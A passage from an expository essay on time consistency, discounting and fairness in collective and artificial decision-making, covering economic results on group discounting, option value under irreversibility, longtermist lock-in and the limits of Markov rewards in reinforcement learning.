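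A group therefore can't ignore the past if one member's preferences depend on it. If Alice enjoys wine only after a dry day, the group has to know what she drank yesterday. The group also can't ignore the past if it cares about equality between whole lives, even when every member's utility is additive. Suppose a planner has 16 units of welfare to give out on each of two days, ranks plans by the sum of the square roots of people's totals, and decides to give Alice the first 16 and Bob the second. This plan scores √16 + √16 = 8. Splitting the second day's 16 equally would score only √24 + √8, or about 7.7. But if the planner counts only welfare still to come, on the second day the split scores about 5.7 and the original plan scores 4. To stick to the original plan, the planner has to remember that Alice has already received 16.

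Stationarity is even more demanding. Models of whole economies usually assume a stationary welfare function. In *Can Social Preferences be both Stationary and Paretian?*, Zuber (2011) found that such a function can respect the Pareto principle only if everyone has additive preferences with the same constant discount rate and the planner is a utilitarian.

### A patient partner and an impatient one

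People have good reasons to discount at different rates. Jackson and Yariv (2011), in *Collective Dynamic Choice*, cite an estimate from Canadian data that the wife of a 65-year-old man can expect to live about 50 per cent longer than he will. If each spouse weights future years by their own chance of being alive, they will disagree about how much to save, even if neither is impatient.

In the paper's example, Constantine and Patience share everything they consume and choose the option with the greater combined value. Constantine's daily discount factor is 0.5 and Patience's is 0.8. If they can have 10 units today or 15 tomorrow, the 10 counts for 20 and the 15 counts for 15 × (0.5 + 0.8) = 19.5, so they take the 10. If both options are a day further away, the 10 counts for 13 and the 15 for 13.35, so they plan to wait, but when the day comes they take the 10. Neither would switch alone,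 because Constantine would always take the 10 and Patience would always wait for the 15.

The couple reverses its plan because Constantine discounts later days more heavily than Patience does. Their joint discount factor is 0.65 between today and tomorrow, about 0.68 between tomorrow and the day after, and almost 0.8 ten days from now, when Patience's preferences carry nearly all the remaining weight. Jackson and Yariv show that adding up people's utilities always creates this bias towards the present when their discount factors differ. If a population's discount factors are spread evenly from 0 to 1, the average weight on a period t steps away follows the hyperbolic formula 1/(1 + t). So the town that approved a sacrifice and abandoned it four periods later could consist entirely of people who never change their own plans.

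Other ways of combining preferences have similar problems. Jackson and Yariv prove that any collective utility function that respects unanimous preferences must either follow one member's preferences, as in a dictatorship, or be time inconsistent by their definition. Their proof differs from Zuber's because it covers people who share all their consumption, so what one person gets can't change without changing for everyone. Majority voting can produce a cycle, with one majority preferring plan A to B, another preferring B to C, and a third preferring C to A.

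They also tested the prediction in *Present Bias and Collective Dynamic Choice in the Lab* (2014), by asking people to choose streams of payments for other participants with different assigned discount factors. Three quarters of these planners were biased towards the present, and fewer than 2 per cent were time consistent by the researchers' definition. About a third chose as if they were only adding up payoffs. The others also gave some weight to how unequal the payoffs were.

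### Giving up time invariance

Millner and Heal reply that Jackson and Yariv's definition of time consistency combines stationarity with time invariance. A group whose members discount differently can't be stationary without a dictator, so it can't be both time consistent and time invariant. But it can be time consistent if it lets its rule change with the date. They prove that a group that adds up its members' discounted utilities will keep its plans only if member i's weight at date t is proportional to

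wi × βi^t,

where wi is the member's initial weight and βi is their discount factor.

Constantine and Patience have equal weights today, which become 0.5 and 0.8 tomorrow. If they then choose between 10 immediately and 15 a day later, the 10 is worth 0.5 × 10 + 0.8 × 10 = 13, and the 15 is worth 0.5 × 7.5 + 0.8 × 12 = 13.35. The two options had the same values the day before, so the couple waits as planned.

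The laboratory results don't settle whether planners would do the same. In one pair of questions, planners chose between 105 units now and 160 a period later, and then between the same amounts with both delayed by one more period. Someone adding up utilities for Constantine and Patience would take the 105 in the first question (210 against 208) and the 160 in the second (142.4 against 136.5). Those answers violate stationarity, but Millner and Heal point out that to show time inconsistency, the experimenters would have had to wait a period and ask the planners to choose again. They find more relevant evidence in a study of household spending by Adams and colleagues (2014). Those households didn't behave as if their members shared one discount factor, but weights that change with the date fitted much of their behaviour.

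The changing weights produce the same ranking as adding up both partners' utilities from day zero onwards, discounting them back to that day, and always weighting the partners equally. Past utilities cancel because they are the same for every option. After ten days, Constantine has less than 1 per cent of the total weight, which may seem unfair to impatient people. He has little influence over day ten because, judged from day zero, it contributes very little to his total. The objective is a sum over people and dates, and to apply it the couple needs to know today's date but not what happened before.

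Millner and Heal defend the rule with a story about twins. Ada, who is impatient, and Bertha, who is patient, inherit a fortune when they turn 60, and a planner gives each half. Ten years later, Ada has spent much more of her half than Bertha. A time-invariant planner treats the twins as if they had just inherited what is left, so it takes some of Bertha's savings and gives them to Ada. Millner and Heal expect most people to think Ada should take responsibility for her spending.

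The story supports time consistency, but it relies on facts about the past that weights based on the date can't reflect. If Ada spends her share as quickly as the original plan allowed, the planner has no reason to intervene. Suppose instead that her money is gone by the time she is 65, years ahead of the plan. A planner who knows only the date, the twins' preferences and how much money is left would divide Bertha's savings in the same way whether Ada had gambled her share away or lost it to a thief. To treat the two cases differently, the planner needs to know how Ada lost the money.

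### Different generations, or a weaker Pareto principle

For successive generations, Millner and Heal find time invariance more realistic. They imagine a country with enough oil to last for generations. The citizens alive in each period decide how much to extract, and some care more than others about their descendants. If each generation reaches its own compromise between these opinions, the country will use the same procedure at every date and will probably revise the plans it inherits. This is a prediction about how groups behave, not a reason they ought to behave that way. A planner who added up the lifetime utilities of everyone ever born would be time consistent, but present citizens would have to set aside their own opinions about how much later generations matter.

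Hayashi and Lombardi (2020), in *Social discount rate*, have a different objection to rules that change with the date. They worry that time consistency becomes trivial, because a group can always pick any ranking on the first day and stick to it. They also describe a society with one patient member and one who cares only about today. Any plan that respects both preferences gives the second person nothing from tomorrow onwards, and a consistent planner must keep to that plan for ever. They doubt that anyone could commit to this.

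They keep stationarity and weaken the Pareto principle. Under their "consensus Pareto" principle, the group must follow its members' shared preference only if the preferred plan is better for each member at every member's discount rate. Suppose utility equals consumption and Constantine and Patience now consume separately. Under an equal plan, both get 10 today and 10 tomorrow. Under a trade, Constantine gets 17 today and nothing tomorrow, while Patience gets 3 today and 20 tomorrow. Both prefer the trade, because Constantine values it at 17 and the equal plan at 15, while Patience values them at 19 and 18. But at Patience's discount factor, Constantine's part of the trade is worth only 17, compared with 18 under the equal plan, so the group may refuse the trade under the weaker principle.

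Hayashi and Lombardi prove that a group following this principle and their other axioms must adopt the discount rate of one of its members, such as the median member. They justify ignoring some unanimous preferences on the grounds that patience depends partly on upbringing and social circumstances, for which people aren't fully responsible. This argument is stronger for someone who never had a chance to learn to plan than for a couple who have thought about a trade and both want it.

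### The procrastinating agent

The same conflict can arise within a single decision maker that has several aims. *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards* (Pitis, 2023) is about artificial agents, such as a household robot that serves a married couple, but its main example is procrastination. At each step, an agent can either play or work. Play is worth 0.5 per step, with a discount factor of 0.5 because the agent cares mainly about playing now. Work is worth 0.3 per step, with a discount factor of 0.9 because most of its benefits come later.

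| Plan | Value at the start |
|---|---|
| Always work | 3.00 |
| Play once, then always work | 3.20 |
| Play twice, then always work | 3.18 |
| Always play | 1.00 |

Always working is worth 0.3 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + ...) = 3, and playing once before starting work is worth 0.5 + 0.9 × 3 = 3.2. The agent therefore plays now and plans to work from the next step on. If it replans at every step using the same values, it reaches the same conclusion each time and never works, which is the worst plan in the table.

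Pitis proves that when aims can have different discount factors, there is no general way to combine them into a fair and consistent ranking that depends only on the current state. He assumes that each aim ranks gambles by expected value and is time consistent, and he requires the same of the combined ranking. The combined ranking must also give every aim some influence and be indifferent between two options whenever all the aims are.

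The proof starts from Harsanyi's theorem, which implies that the combined value is a weighted sum, w1V1 + w2V2. Suppose two futures are equally good for aim 1 but not for aim 2. The difference in their combined value then comes entirely from aim 2. If both futures start one step later, after the same action, this difference shrinks by aim 2's discount factor, so the combined ranking must use that factor. The same reasoning, applied to two futures that are equally good for aim 2 but not for aim 1, shows that the combined ranking must use aim 1's discount factor. It can't use both unless the two factors are equal.

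This proof uses the same weights before and after the delay. Pitis avoids the contradiction by multiplying each weight by that aim's discount factor after every step, which is also how Millner and Heal update people's weights. If each aim has an initial weight of 1, the weights at the second step are 0.5 for play and 0.9 for work. Playing again before starting work is then worth 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.9 × 0.9 × 3 = 2.68, and starting work at once is worth 0.9 × 3 = 2.70, so the agent starts work, as it originally planned.

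In this example, the agent needs to know only the time step, although Pitis says that it must keep track of past play and that its reward therefore can't be a Markov reward. After t steps the weights are 0.5^t for play and 0.9^t for work, whatever the agent has done. A step of play at time t contributes 0.5 × 0.5^t to the total, and a step of work contributes 0.3 × 0.9^t. Play contributes more at the first step (0.5 against 0.3), work contributes more at the second (0.27 against 0.25), and work's relative advantage grows after that. The repaired objective is a sum over time, and an agent with a clock can maximise it without any record of its actions. If the agent were forced to work at the first step, it would still work at the second rather than make up for the missed play.

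The theorem also allows discount factors that depend on the agent's actions, in which case a clock is no longer enough. Suppose the weight on play halves after each step of play but stays the same after each step of work. The weight after ten steps then depends on how many of them the agent spent playing. Pitis shows that the agent can store one running number for each aim instead of a complete record of its past.

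### How long should an old plan bind?

A perfectly consistent agent always acts on the preferences it had at the first step, even if they later change. Pitis objects that people alive now shouldn't have to carry out the preferences of their ancestors. His alternative, historical discounting, lets the influence of old preferences fade. At each step, the weight on an aim is η times the weight carried over from the past plus (1 − η) times the weight it would have if the agent started afresh. If η is 1, the agent is perfectly consistent, and if η is 0, it makes a new plan at every step.

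Pitis tries this on an agent whose tastes change over the first ten steps. The agent comes to value occasional play, with a discount factor of 0.9. Playing is worth 0.5, but only if the agent hasn't played for a while. The table shows the resulting plans and their value under the agent's original preferences.

| η | Resulting plan | Value by the original preferences |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Play for 5 steps, then every 10 steps | 2.635 |
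| 0.5 | Play for 3 steps, then every 10 steps | 2.932 |
| 0.9 | Play once, work for 14 steps, then play every 10 steps | 3.105 |
| 0.98 | Play once, work for 50 steps, then play every 10 steps | 3.198 |
| 1 | Play once, then always work | 3.200 |

With η at 0.98, the plan is almost as good by the original preferences as a perfectly consistent plan, and it eventually follows the later preferences. The loss is small because the original preferences put almost no weight on anything after the fiftieth step. A generation that cared as much about distant centuries as about its own would lose much more if its successors gradually dropped its plans. The agent also has to remember whether it has played recently, but only because the new taste depends on that; the fading weights depend only on the date.

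### When it matters what happened

A group sometimes has to look back even if its members are equally patient. In *Time-consistent fair social choice*, Miyagishima (2023) finds that fairness and time consistency conflict even when everyone has the same preferences. Suppose Al was born rich, lived well and wasted his money, while Bill was born poor and saved. Al is now the poorer of the two, and the group has to decide whether to transfer some of Bill's consumption to Al.

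Miyagishima considers a fairness condition that ignores the past. If people's consumption will stay constant from now on and one person will have nothing, then transferring some consumption to that person from someone who would still be better off afterwards is an improvement. To show that this condition can't be combined with the Pareto principle and time consistency, he uses an example with two people whose utility equals their consumption and whose discount factor is one half. Since ½ + ¼ + ⅛ + … = 1, consuming 10 in every period from period one onwards is worth 10 in period zero.

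| Plan | Al's consumption | Bill's consumption | Al's lifetime utility | Bill's lifetime utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20, then always 0 | 0, then always 10 | 20 | 10 |
| B | 20, then always 2 | 0, then always 8 | 22 | 8 |
| C | 8, then always 12 | 8, then always 2 | 20 | 10 |
| D | 8, then always 14 | 8, then always 0 | 22 | 8 |

In period one, the fairness condition favours B over A, because Al has nothing under A. Time consistency implies that B was also better than A in period zero. Al and Bill are each indifferent between A and C, and between B and D, so the Pareto principle implies that D is better than C. Time consistency then requires D to be better in period one too. But D leaves Bill with nothing while Al has 14, so the fairness condition favours C over D.

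Weights that depend on the date can't remove this contradiction, because Al and Bill discount at the same rate and their relative weights would never change. Miyagishima replaces the fairness condition with one that takes the past into account. Under the maximin rule he derives, the group calculates for each person the constant level of consumption that, from period zero onwards, would have been exactly as good for them as the life they actually get. It then chooses the plan in which the lowest of these levels is highest.

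In this example, each person's level is half their lifetime utility. Without a transfer (plan A), the levels are 10 for Al and 5 for Bill. Transferring savings from Bill to Al (plan B) would make them 11 and 4, so the group doesn't do it. But if Al had consumed only 6 in period zero, the levels would be 3 and 5 without the transfer and 4 each with it, and the group would make the transfer. The date and the options in period one are the same in both cases, but the right choice depends on how much Al consumed earlier, so the group has to keep a running total for each person.

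Miyagishima's rule measures past consumption, though he presents it as a way to hold people responsible for their choices. Al didn't choose to be born rich, but his comfortable childhood counts against him as much as the money he wasted. The rule would give the same answer if the 20 units he consumed had paid for a luxury his parents insisted on. So it is better suited to making people's whole lives more equal than to judging who deserves help.

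The rule also gives priority to the worst-off person, however small their gain and however large anyone else's loss. Miyagishima notes that a group can use less extreme rules if it drops another of his axioms, which requires that people's utility functions not affect comparisons between constant plans. For example, the group could add up the square roots of lifetime utilities. Plan A would then score about 7.6 and plan B about 7.5, so the group would still refuse the transfer. If Al had consumed only 6, the transfer would raise the score from about 5.61 to 5.66, so the group would accept it. As with the doctor's two patients, the value of a gain depends on how much the person has already had.

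### The ant, the grasshopper and the second coin flip

Hayashi (2015), in *Consistent updating of social welfare functions*, argues more generally that groups shouldn't treat the past as irrelevant, even if individuals should. In his version of Aesop's fable, an ant and a grasshopper each have 2 units of food in summer. The ant eats 1 and saves 1, and the grasshopper eats both. A planner who looks only at the winter would divide the remaining unit equally. The ant would then eat 1 in summer and 0.5 in winter, and the grasshopper 2 and 0.5. Nobody would have called that plan fair at the start.

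Chances can matter as well as consumption. In an example that Hayashi takes from the economist Mark Machina, a mother who values fair chances, as Diamond did, flips a coin to decide which of her two children gets a treat. Her son Benjamin loses and demands another flip. If she agreed, his chance of winning would have been ¾ from the start. She replies that he has had his chance. She has to remember the first flip, or she would keep flipping for ever.

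Hayashi requires every later judgment to satisfy the same principles as the first one, with weights on people's interests that the group updates in a consistent way. He doesn't think it is enough to remember an old decision and carry it out, an attitude he parodies as "Grasshopper, you should die. Why? Because we decided that before." He also imagines someone who plans to eat twice as much cake today as on each later day, and who sticks to the plan. The plan is consistent, but if today is special because it is today, tomorrow will be special when it arrives. Courts face a similar requirement when they award compensation. They look at what happened and at what the parties could have agreed to, but they still have to give reasons that hold now.

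### Which premise to give up

Zuber's theorem leaves open which of its conditions a group should sacrifice, and the other authors choose differently.

| What the group gives up | Who gives it up | What the group has to remember |
|---|---|---|
| Time consistency | Jackson and Yariv, who see no way to keep it without a dictator | Nothing, though it may need ways to bind itself |
| Time invariance | Millner and Heal | The date |
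| Fixed weights on different aims | Pitis | The date, or past events if discount factors depend on them |
| The full Pareto principle | Hayashi and Lombardi | Nothing |
| Helping the worst-off whatever their past | Miyagishima | Each person's past consumption |
| Looking only forward | Hayashi | What people received, and sometimes what chances they had |

If members disagree only about patience, giving up time invariance seems the smallest sacrifice. The group still satisfies the Pareto principle and sticks to its plans, and its objective remains a sum. This is less attractive when the group's membership changes, because later generations never agreed to the starting date. If the group also wants people's whole lives to be more equal, it has to take into account how each person has fared as well as the date.

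That kind of memory has limits. Suppose a flood ruins ten years for people in one region, which then recovers completely. Under the square-root formula, helping a survivor counts for more than helping someone of the same age from another region, even if their lives are now equally good. Once the last survivor dies, the formula ranks plans for the two regions as if the flood had never happened, unless the flood left people born later worse off.

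## Can an additive objective by itself avoid irreversible harm?

An additive objective may need no separate rule against irreversible harm, because it already counts every later period that the harm would ruin. By contrast, a group that wants to treat people fairly over their whole lives may have to consider what has already happened to them.

In the earlier model of survival, where each period is worth 1 and the risk of permanent ruin is 1 per cent after each one, the expected total value is 100. Immediate ruin would therefore destroy 100 times as much expected value as a disaster that wiped out only the present period.

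Halving the risk permanently would double this total, but halving it for only one period would add just half a period. *High risk, low reward* points out that, in this model, the gain from halving it for one period is the same however high the risk is. If the risk is 20 per cent instead of 1 per cent, halving it permanently adds only 5 periods instead of 100. When the risk is high and stays high, the future will probably be short whatever we do about the present risk.

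The sum can still place a high value on protection when present risk is high, provided that later risk is low. Suppose the risk is 20 per cent after the present period and 0.1 per cent after each later one. The expected total is then 801, and halving the present risk raises it by 100. The idea that risk is high now but will soon fall is called the time of perils hypothesis. *High risk, low reward* argues that it lacks good support, while many people who work on existential risk accept it. The two sides disagree about future risks, but both can add up the periods in the same way.

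### A valley worth keeping

Irreversible choices also matter when all they do is remove an option. The classic analyses are Arrow and Fisher's *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974) and Henry's *Investment decisions under uncertainty* (1974). Suppose a planner can either preserve a valley or irreversibly develop it. Developing it yields 5 now and 9 later. Preserving it yields 3 now and either 20 or 0 later, with equal chances, depending on how valuable the wild valley turns out to be. A planner who preserves it now can still develop it later and get 9.

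| Plan | Now | Later, on average | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Develop now | 5 | 9 | 14 |
| Preserve now, choose again without new information | 3 | 10 | 13 |
| Preserve now, learn the valley's value, then choose | 3 | 14.5 | 17.5 |

Without new information, a planner who preserves the valley now would also keep it in the later period, because an average of 10 is better than 9. Preserving then has a total value of 13, compared with 14 for developing now. But a planner who will learn the valley's value before the later period can keep it if it is worth 20 and develop it if it is worth 0. The later period is then worth (20 + 9)/2 = 14.5 on average, which raises the total for preserving to 17.5, compared with 14 for developing now.

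If the planner preserves the valley for now, the gain from learning is 17.5 − 13 = 4.5. Traeger (2013), in *What's the Option?*, defines this gain as the quasi-option value. It is much larger than the one unit by which development seemed better.

A planner who simply adds up expected benefits would still get the 4.5, without any dislike of risk or special respect for nature. Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, derives the result for such a planner. It corrects the mistake of replacing an uncertain benefit with its average too early. An analyst who writes down 10 for the wild valley at the start leaves out the planner's chance to respond to what the valley is really worth. Henry's example was a ring road around Paris that would run through public forests. He proved that using averages this way leads to irreversible decisions more often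 than is best, even for someone indifferent to risk.

The 17.5 therefore already includes the quasi-option value, which should not be added again at the end. Fisher and Hanemann (1985) explain in *Quasi-Option Value* that a correct analysis includes it. The quasi-option value also differs from the planner's overall gain from being able to wait and learn. A planner who could develop only now or never would develop now and get 14, so the overall gain is only 3.5. Economists who study business investment call this overall gain the option value. Fisher treated the two measures as equivalent, but Traeger shows that they can differ.

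An additive objective doesn't rule out irreversible choices either. If development yielded 9 now instead of 5, the total would be 18 for developing now and 17.5 for waiting, even though waiting would still bring useful information. The objective is additive throughout and doesn't depend on history. Developing the valley leaves the planner with fewer options, but the planner still ranks them by what they will yield.

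### Which effects last?

The valley's planner knows that development is permanent, but it is much harder to know which effects of our actions will last for thousands of years. Critics of longtermism often object that nearly all of these effects will fade. Many of these critics make an exception for extinction, which would leave protecting human survival as the only reliable way to improve the distant future.

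In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), William MacAskill replies that other events this century could have effects just as lasting. He thinks answering the objection requires effects that could easily not have happened, that would last for a meaningful fraction of civilisation's future, and that would predictably make that future better or worse. He describes seven mechanisms that might produce such effects.

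Four of these would give people more control over the future. A government could use AI systems to enforce a constitution, and periodically reload the original system to check that later versions still followed the constitution. Rulers could stop ageing, or survive as digital minds. People could design the values of the next generation, or alter their own minds so that no evidence could change a favoured belief.

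The other three would remove things that usually upset long-term plans. New inventions would stop disrupting society once there was little left to invent. A dominant power might have no rivals. And if star systems were easy to defend, whoever settled them first could keep them.

A world government that is secure for 10 years could also use that time to become secure for another 20, and then for 40. MacAskill calls this "lock-in escape velocity". The decisive moment could then come well before anyone has the technology for permanent control.

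Empires and moral codes have rarely lasted, which seems to count against all this. MacAskill compares the past to a spinning roulette wheel, where the ball moves unpredictably until it settles in one slot. The comparison shows that past change is compatible with future stability, but not that stability is likely. He isn't confident that these events will happen, and his case depends heavily on the arrival of AI that can do most human intellectual work. A reader of his summary, Forethought's *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone*, asked whether several immortal powers with conflicting values would keep competing, and their values keep evolving as a result. One possible answer is that each power could hold its own star systems against the others, but it's uncertain whether star systems can be defended.

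This dispute is about how long effects last, not about whether value is additive. Suppose a reform adds 1 to the value of the present period. If its effect halves in each later period, it adds about 2 in all, even if civilisation lasts for a million periods. If the effect instead stays at full size but has a 1 per cent chance of ending after each period, the expected total is 100. People who disagree about washing out can accept both calculations and still disagree about which one describes the reform. An evaluator who cared only about the worst period, rather than the sum, would also need to know how long the effects last.

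Even the loss from extinction depends on what happens afterwards. MacAskill thinks that if most other mammals survived us, another species would more likely than not rebuild civilisation. If no species did, he gives about even odds that aliens would eventually settle our part of the universe. If a replacement would be as good as human civilisation and has a 75 per cent chance of appearing, the expected loss from extinction is only 25 of the 100 units in the ruin model. A permanent regime that lowered the value of every period from 1 to 0.3 would reduce the total by 70. An additive evaluator who accepted these figures would worry more about the regime than about extinction.

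### When learning favours acting sooner

In the valley, information arrives whether or not the planner develops anything, but in other cases it arrives only if someone acts. Fisher and Hanemann's example is oil off the California coast, where a company may have to drill exploratory wells to find out how much there is. The prospect of learning then strengthens the case for some development.

How much development the chance to learn justifies depends on how much is needed to get the information. Suppose the only way to find out what the wild valley is worth is to develop a tenth of it. Developing that tenth yields 3.2 now and about 13.95 later, or about 17.15 in total, which is more than developing everything (14) or preserving everything (13). Fisher and Hanemann think such cases are less common than those where people can learn without developing the land. When people are unsure what they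 would lose by destroying a habitat, they can usually find out by research, such as studying its plants for possible medicines.

Learning can also reduce caution when information arrives by itself. Narain, Hanemann and Fisher (2002), in *Uncertainty, Learning, and the Irreversibility Effect*, discuss a saver who will find out in the second of three periods how well later savings will pay. If the saver cares a lot about steady consumption, they can choose to save less in the first period because they expect the news to help them use their money better later. This saver still adds up utility across periods, but values an extra unit of consumption much less in a period that already has plenty. Narain and colleagues find that the usual preference for flexibility holds when the evaluator sums benefits over time and doesn't care how evenly they are spread.

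Both emitting carbon and cutting emissions can have irreversible effects. Carbon can stay in the atmosphere for centuries, but a country that builds special equipment to cut emissions may be unable to use it for anything else. In *Global Warming, Irreversibility and Learning*, Ulph and Ulph (1997) found that even the simplest model of global warming does not meet the known conditions under which learning is sure to favour flexibility. For most of the parameter values they tried, the prospect of better information lowered the optimal emission cuts today.

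Making smaller emissions cuts now is different from making none until the science is settled. *Learning and climate change* (O'Neill, Crutzen and colleagues, 2006) reports a clear consensus that the prospect of learning more doesn't justify postponing emission reductions. So an additive evaluator can't rely on a general rule such as "wait" or "act at once", because the right choice depends on which costs are permanent and on what people will learn and when.

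### Ruin at a discount

A discounted sum is also additive, but it can give permanent ruin very little weight. At 3 per cent a year, a loss today counts about 2.6 million times as much as the same loss in 500 years. Suppose every year is equally good, and civilisation ends in 500 years when it could have gone on for ever. At that rate, all the lost years together count about as much as seven minutes of the present year.

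A better forecast wouldn't help, because the evaluator may already know exactly when the ruin will come. *The Further Future* makes this point with deaths from escaped radiation. We might expect fewer deaths from a leak in 400 years than from one next year, because people may have found a cure by then. That is a reason to predict fewer deaths, but not to care less about the ones that will occur. At a discount rate of 5 per cent, one death next year outweighs more than 280 million deaths in 400 years. (The essay says a billion, which is too high for that rate.)

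The remedy is a lower discount rate on welfare. Economists may have reason to discount money, since an extra pound does less for someone richer, but this doesn't make a later person's death any less bad. Mogensen, in *The only ethical argument for positive delta*, reports that moral philosophers broadly agree that welfare shouldn't count for less merely because it comes later. He suspects they may have overlooked reasons to give special weight to people closer to us. Derek Parfit had objected that such reasons wouldn't justify discounting grave harms, which surely include permanent ruin.

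An evaluator who is unsure about the right discount rate can average the present values that the plausible rates give, instead of averaging the rates themselves. The economist Martin Weitzman found that the lowest plausible rate then dominates over long periods, as a comment on *The discount rate is not zero* explains. If 1 per cent and 5 per cent are equally likely to be correct, a loss in 500 years counts for about 1/290 as much as the same loss today, compared with 1/2,600,000 at a rate of 3 per cent. Christian Gollier questioned this method because averaging future values gives a different result. Uncertainty about the rate is therefore a weaker reason to protect the distant future than a direct argument for a low rate.

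### Missing risks and mistaken values

A sum can include only the outcomes that someone has thought of. Suppose a new technology would add 5 to a future with an expected total of 100, and the planner's model contains no way for it to go badly wrong, so the planner approves it. If the technology actually has a 10 per cent chance of causing permanent ruin, the expected loss is about 10, and a planner with the same objective would have rejected it had the model included that risk.

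Here the planner needs a better forecast, including some allowance for dangers nobody has imagined. But it is hard to know how large this allowance should be. In the example, the planner goes ahead if the guess is 4 per cent and stops if it is 6 per cent, and the objective does not determine which guess is right. A planner who often faces such choices might reasonably adopt a rule against irreversible steps with poorly understood effects, even if the objective is still a plain sum.

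Mistaken values are a harder problem. In the valley example, suppose the planner is certain that a wild valley will be worth 0 in the later period. Developing now then yields 14, while preserving the valley and developing it later yields 12. The planner also thinks there is a one-half probability that the next generation will come to love the valley and keep it. Because the planner is sure they would be wrong, this possibility lowers the value of preserving from 12 to 3 + 9/2 = 7.5, which gives the planner more reason to develop the valley before people can change their minds.

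Now suppose the planner thinks the next generation would keep the valley only if it really was worth 20. The same prospect raises the value of preserving it to 17.5. So an additive evaluator can protect future choices so that its values can be corrected, but only if it accepts that those values may be wrong and that later people may know better. More research on the valley won't help a planner who has ruled this out.

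This is also the danger in designing the values of future people. MacAskill mentions Max Planck's suggestion that science advances as older scientists die and a new generation replaces them. If moral progress works the same way, parents who could make their children share all their values might end that progress while believing they were protecting what matters.

A rule that protects options directly could help when an evaluator is too confident to see value in keeping them open. It might require an irreversible plan to beat the best reversible one by at least 7 units, which would block the certain planner's plan because its lead is only 6.5. But the rule would also block development in the original valley if developing yielded 11 now, even though developing really would be better, by 20 to 17.5. The rule would also have to specify which options count, since almost every decision closes some.

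Keeping options open also keeps bad ones open. MacAskill points out that leaving the future unsettled can seem reckless, because a fascist regime might take over later. A permanent ban on slavery removes an option that few people would want their descendants to have. A sensible rule would therefore protect people's ability to notice and correct mistakes, not just the number of options they have.

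Such a rule doesn't have to be history-dependent. It can judge each future by the choices it leaves open, regardless of how the present situation came about. It needs information about the past only if it measures losses against an earlier state of the world, as some proposed penalties on the side effects of artificial agents do.

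## What do objectives that look back add for artificial agents?

Penalties on side effects come from reinforcement learning, a branch of artificial intelligence in which a program (the agent) learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. The usual objective is Samuelson's discounted sum, with rewards in place of the value of consumption and γ as the discount factor. The reward at step t is R(sₜ, aₜ), where sₜ is the state of the environment and aₜ is the agent's action. R is a Markov reward because it depends only on the current state and action.

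The computer scientist Richard Sutton proposed the reward hypothesis, which holds that every goal or purpose can be understood as maximising the expected total of some reward. If a Markov reward were always enough, no agent would need an objective that looks back.

### Painting two rooms

In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) found tasks that no Markov reward can express. One has the same structure as the following example. A robot paints a kitchen and then a hall, each either blue or white. The designer accepts the two plans in which the rooms get different colours and rejects the two in which they match.

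Write K for the reward in the kitchen and H for the reward in the hall, with any discount already included. To make the two acceptable plans equally good and better than the others, the designer needs

K(blue) + H(white) = K(white) + H(blue) = M,

where M is the highest total available. Together these four rewards come to 2M. But the same four rewards also make up the two plans with matching rooms, so those plans come to 2M together as well. Neither can exceed M, so each is worth exactly M. Any Markov reward that makes both acceptable plans best therefore makes the unacceptable ones best too.

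The task isn't separable, because the right colour for the hall depends on the colour of the kitchen. A designer who would accept any acceptable house can reward blue in the kitchen and white in the hall, but then the other acceptable plan, a white kitchen and a blue hall, earns less reward. The proof also assumes that the state in the hall doesn't include the kitchen's colour. If it does, a reward of 1 for a hall that differs from the kitchen is enough.

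Abel and colleagues found such tasks in nearly every setting they tried. They drew random sets of acceptable behaviours in small environments, typically with four states and three actions, and some of these sets had no suitable Markov reward. The share of sets with a suitable reward was smaller when the acceptable behaviours were less alike.

### What the reward hypothesis assumes

Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, start from preferences over histories and gambles between them. If these preferences satisfy the usual axioms of expected utility, every history h has a utility u(h). The designer can then reward each new event t by the amount it adds:

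r(t; h) = u(h followed by t) − u(h).

These rewards add up to the utility of the whole history. Any goal that satisfies the axioms is therefore a sum of rewards, but each reward may depend on everything that happened before it. This is the same as including the whole past in the description of the final day, and Bowling and colleagues point out that doing so generally requires a complete memory.

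A Markov reward needs one more axiom. Suppose the same event t comes before either of two futures. The difference in value between the futures must then be γ(t) times what it would be without t, and this multiple must be the same for every pair of futures. Utility then has the form

u(t followed by h) = r(t) + γ(t)u(h).

If γ(t) is always 1, this is a plain sum. If γ(t) can be any non-negative number, the axiom is equivalent to requiring that the ranking of futures never depends on the event before them. For an agent that maximises expected utility, having a Markov reward is therefore almost the same as having an objective that doesn't look back. The multiplicative rule for generations isn't additive, but it fits this form, with reward u and discount factor 1 − εu for a generation with welfare u.

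Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, identify common kinds of task that a Markov reward can't express. One kind combines several rewards. A single Markov reward can replace them only if the agent cares about a weighted sum of them, much as in Harsanyi's theorem. Suppose an agent can earn one unit of either of two rewards at each step and tries to maximize the smaller of its two totals. Its best next step depends on which total is smaller so far.

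As with the square root of the total, caution about the total reward can make the best choice depend on the past. In an example from Bowling and colleagues, an agent receives a reward of 0 or 1 at random, then chooses a second reward of 0 or 1. If it always chooses 1, its total is 1 or 2, with a mean of 1.5 and a variance of 0.25. If it chooses the opposite of the first reward, its total is always 1. An agent that maximizes the mean minus more than twice the variance should choose the opposite, so it has to remember the first reward.

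Skalse and Abate also discuss instructions such as "always be able to return to the start", which concern what could happen, whether or not it does. In a single known environment, a designer can list the states the agent can't return from and penalise it for entering them. But no single Markov reward expresses the instruction in every environment, because these states differ between environments. To follow the instruction, the agent needs to know how its environment works and where it started, but not what it has done since. An objective can therefore protect reversibility in a way that Markov rewards can't, with hardly any reference to the past.

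### Recording a promise

Suppose a household robot can lend a ladder to one of two neighbours, Ann or Ben, on Friday. Lending it to Ann is worth 5 and lending it to Ben is worth 6, so the robot should normally lend it to Ben. But if the robot promised it to Ann on Monday, breaking the promise subtracts 4. Lending it to Ben is then worth only 2, so Ann should get it. The ladder, the neighbours and their needs are the same in both cases.

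If Ann remembers the promise, an additive evaluator can count her disappointment if it is broken. But if she has forgotten it and nobody else heard it, the present state of the neighbourhood doesn't contain the fact that it was made, even though the robot's owner still thinks promises should be kept.

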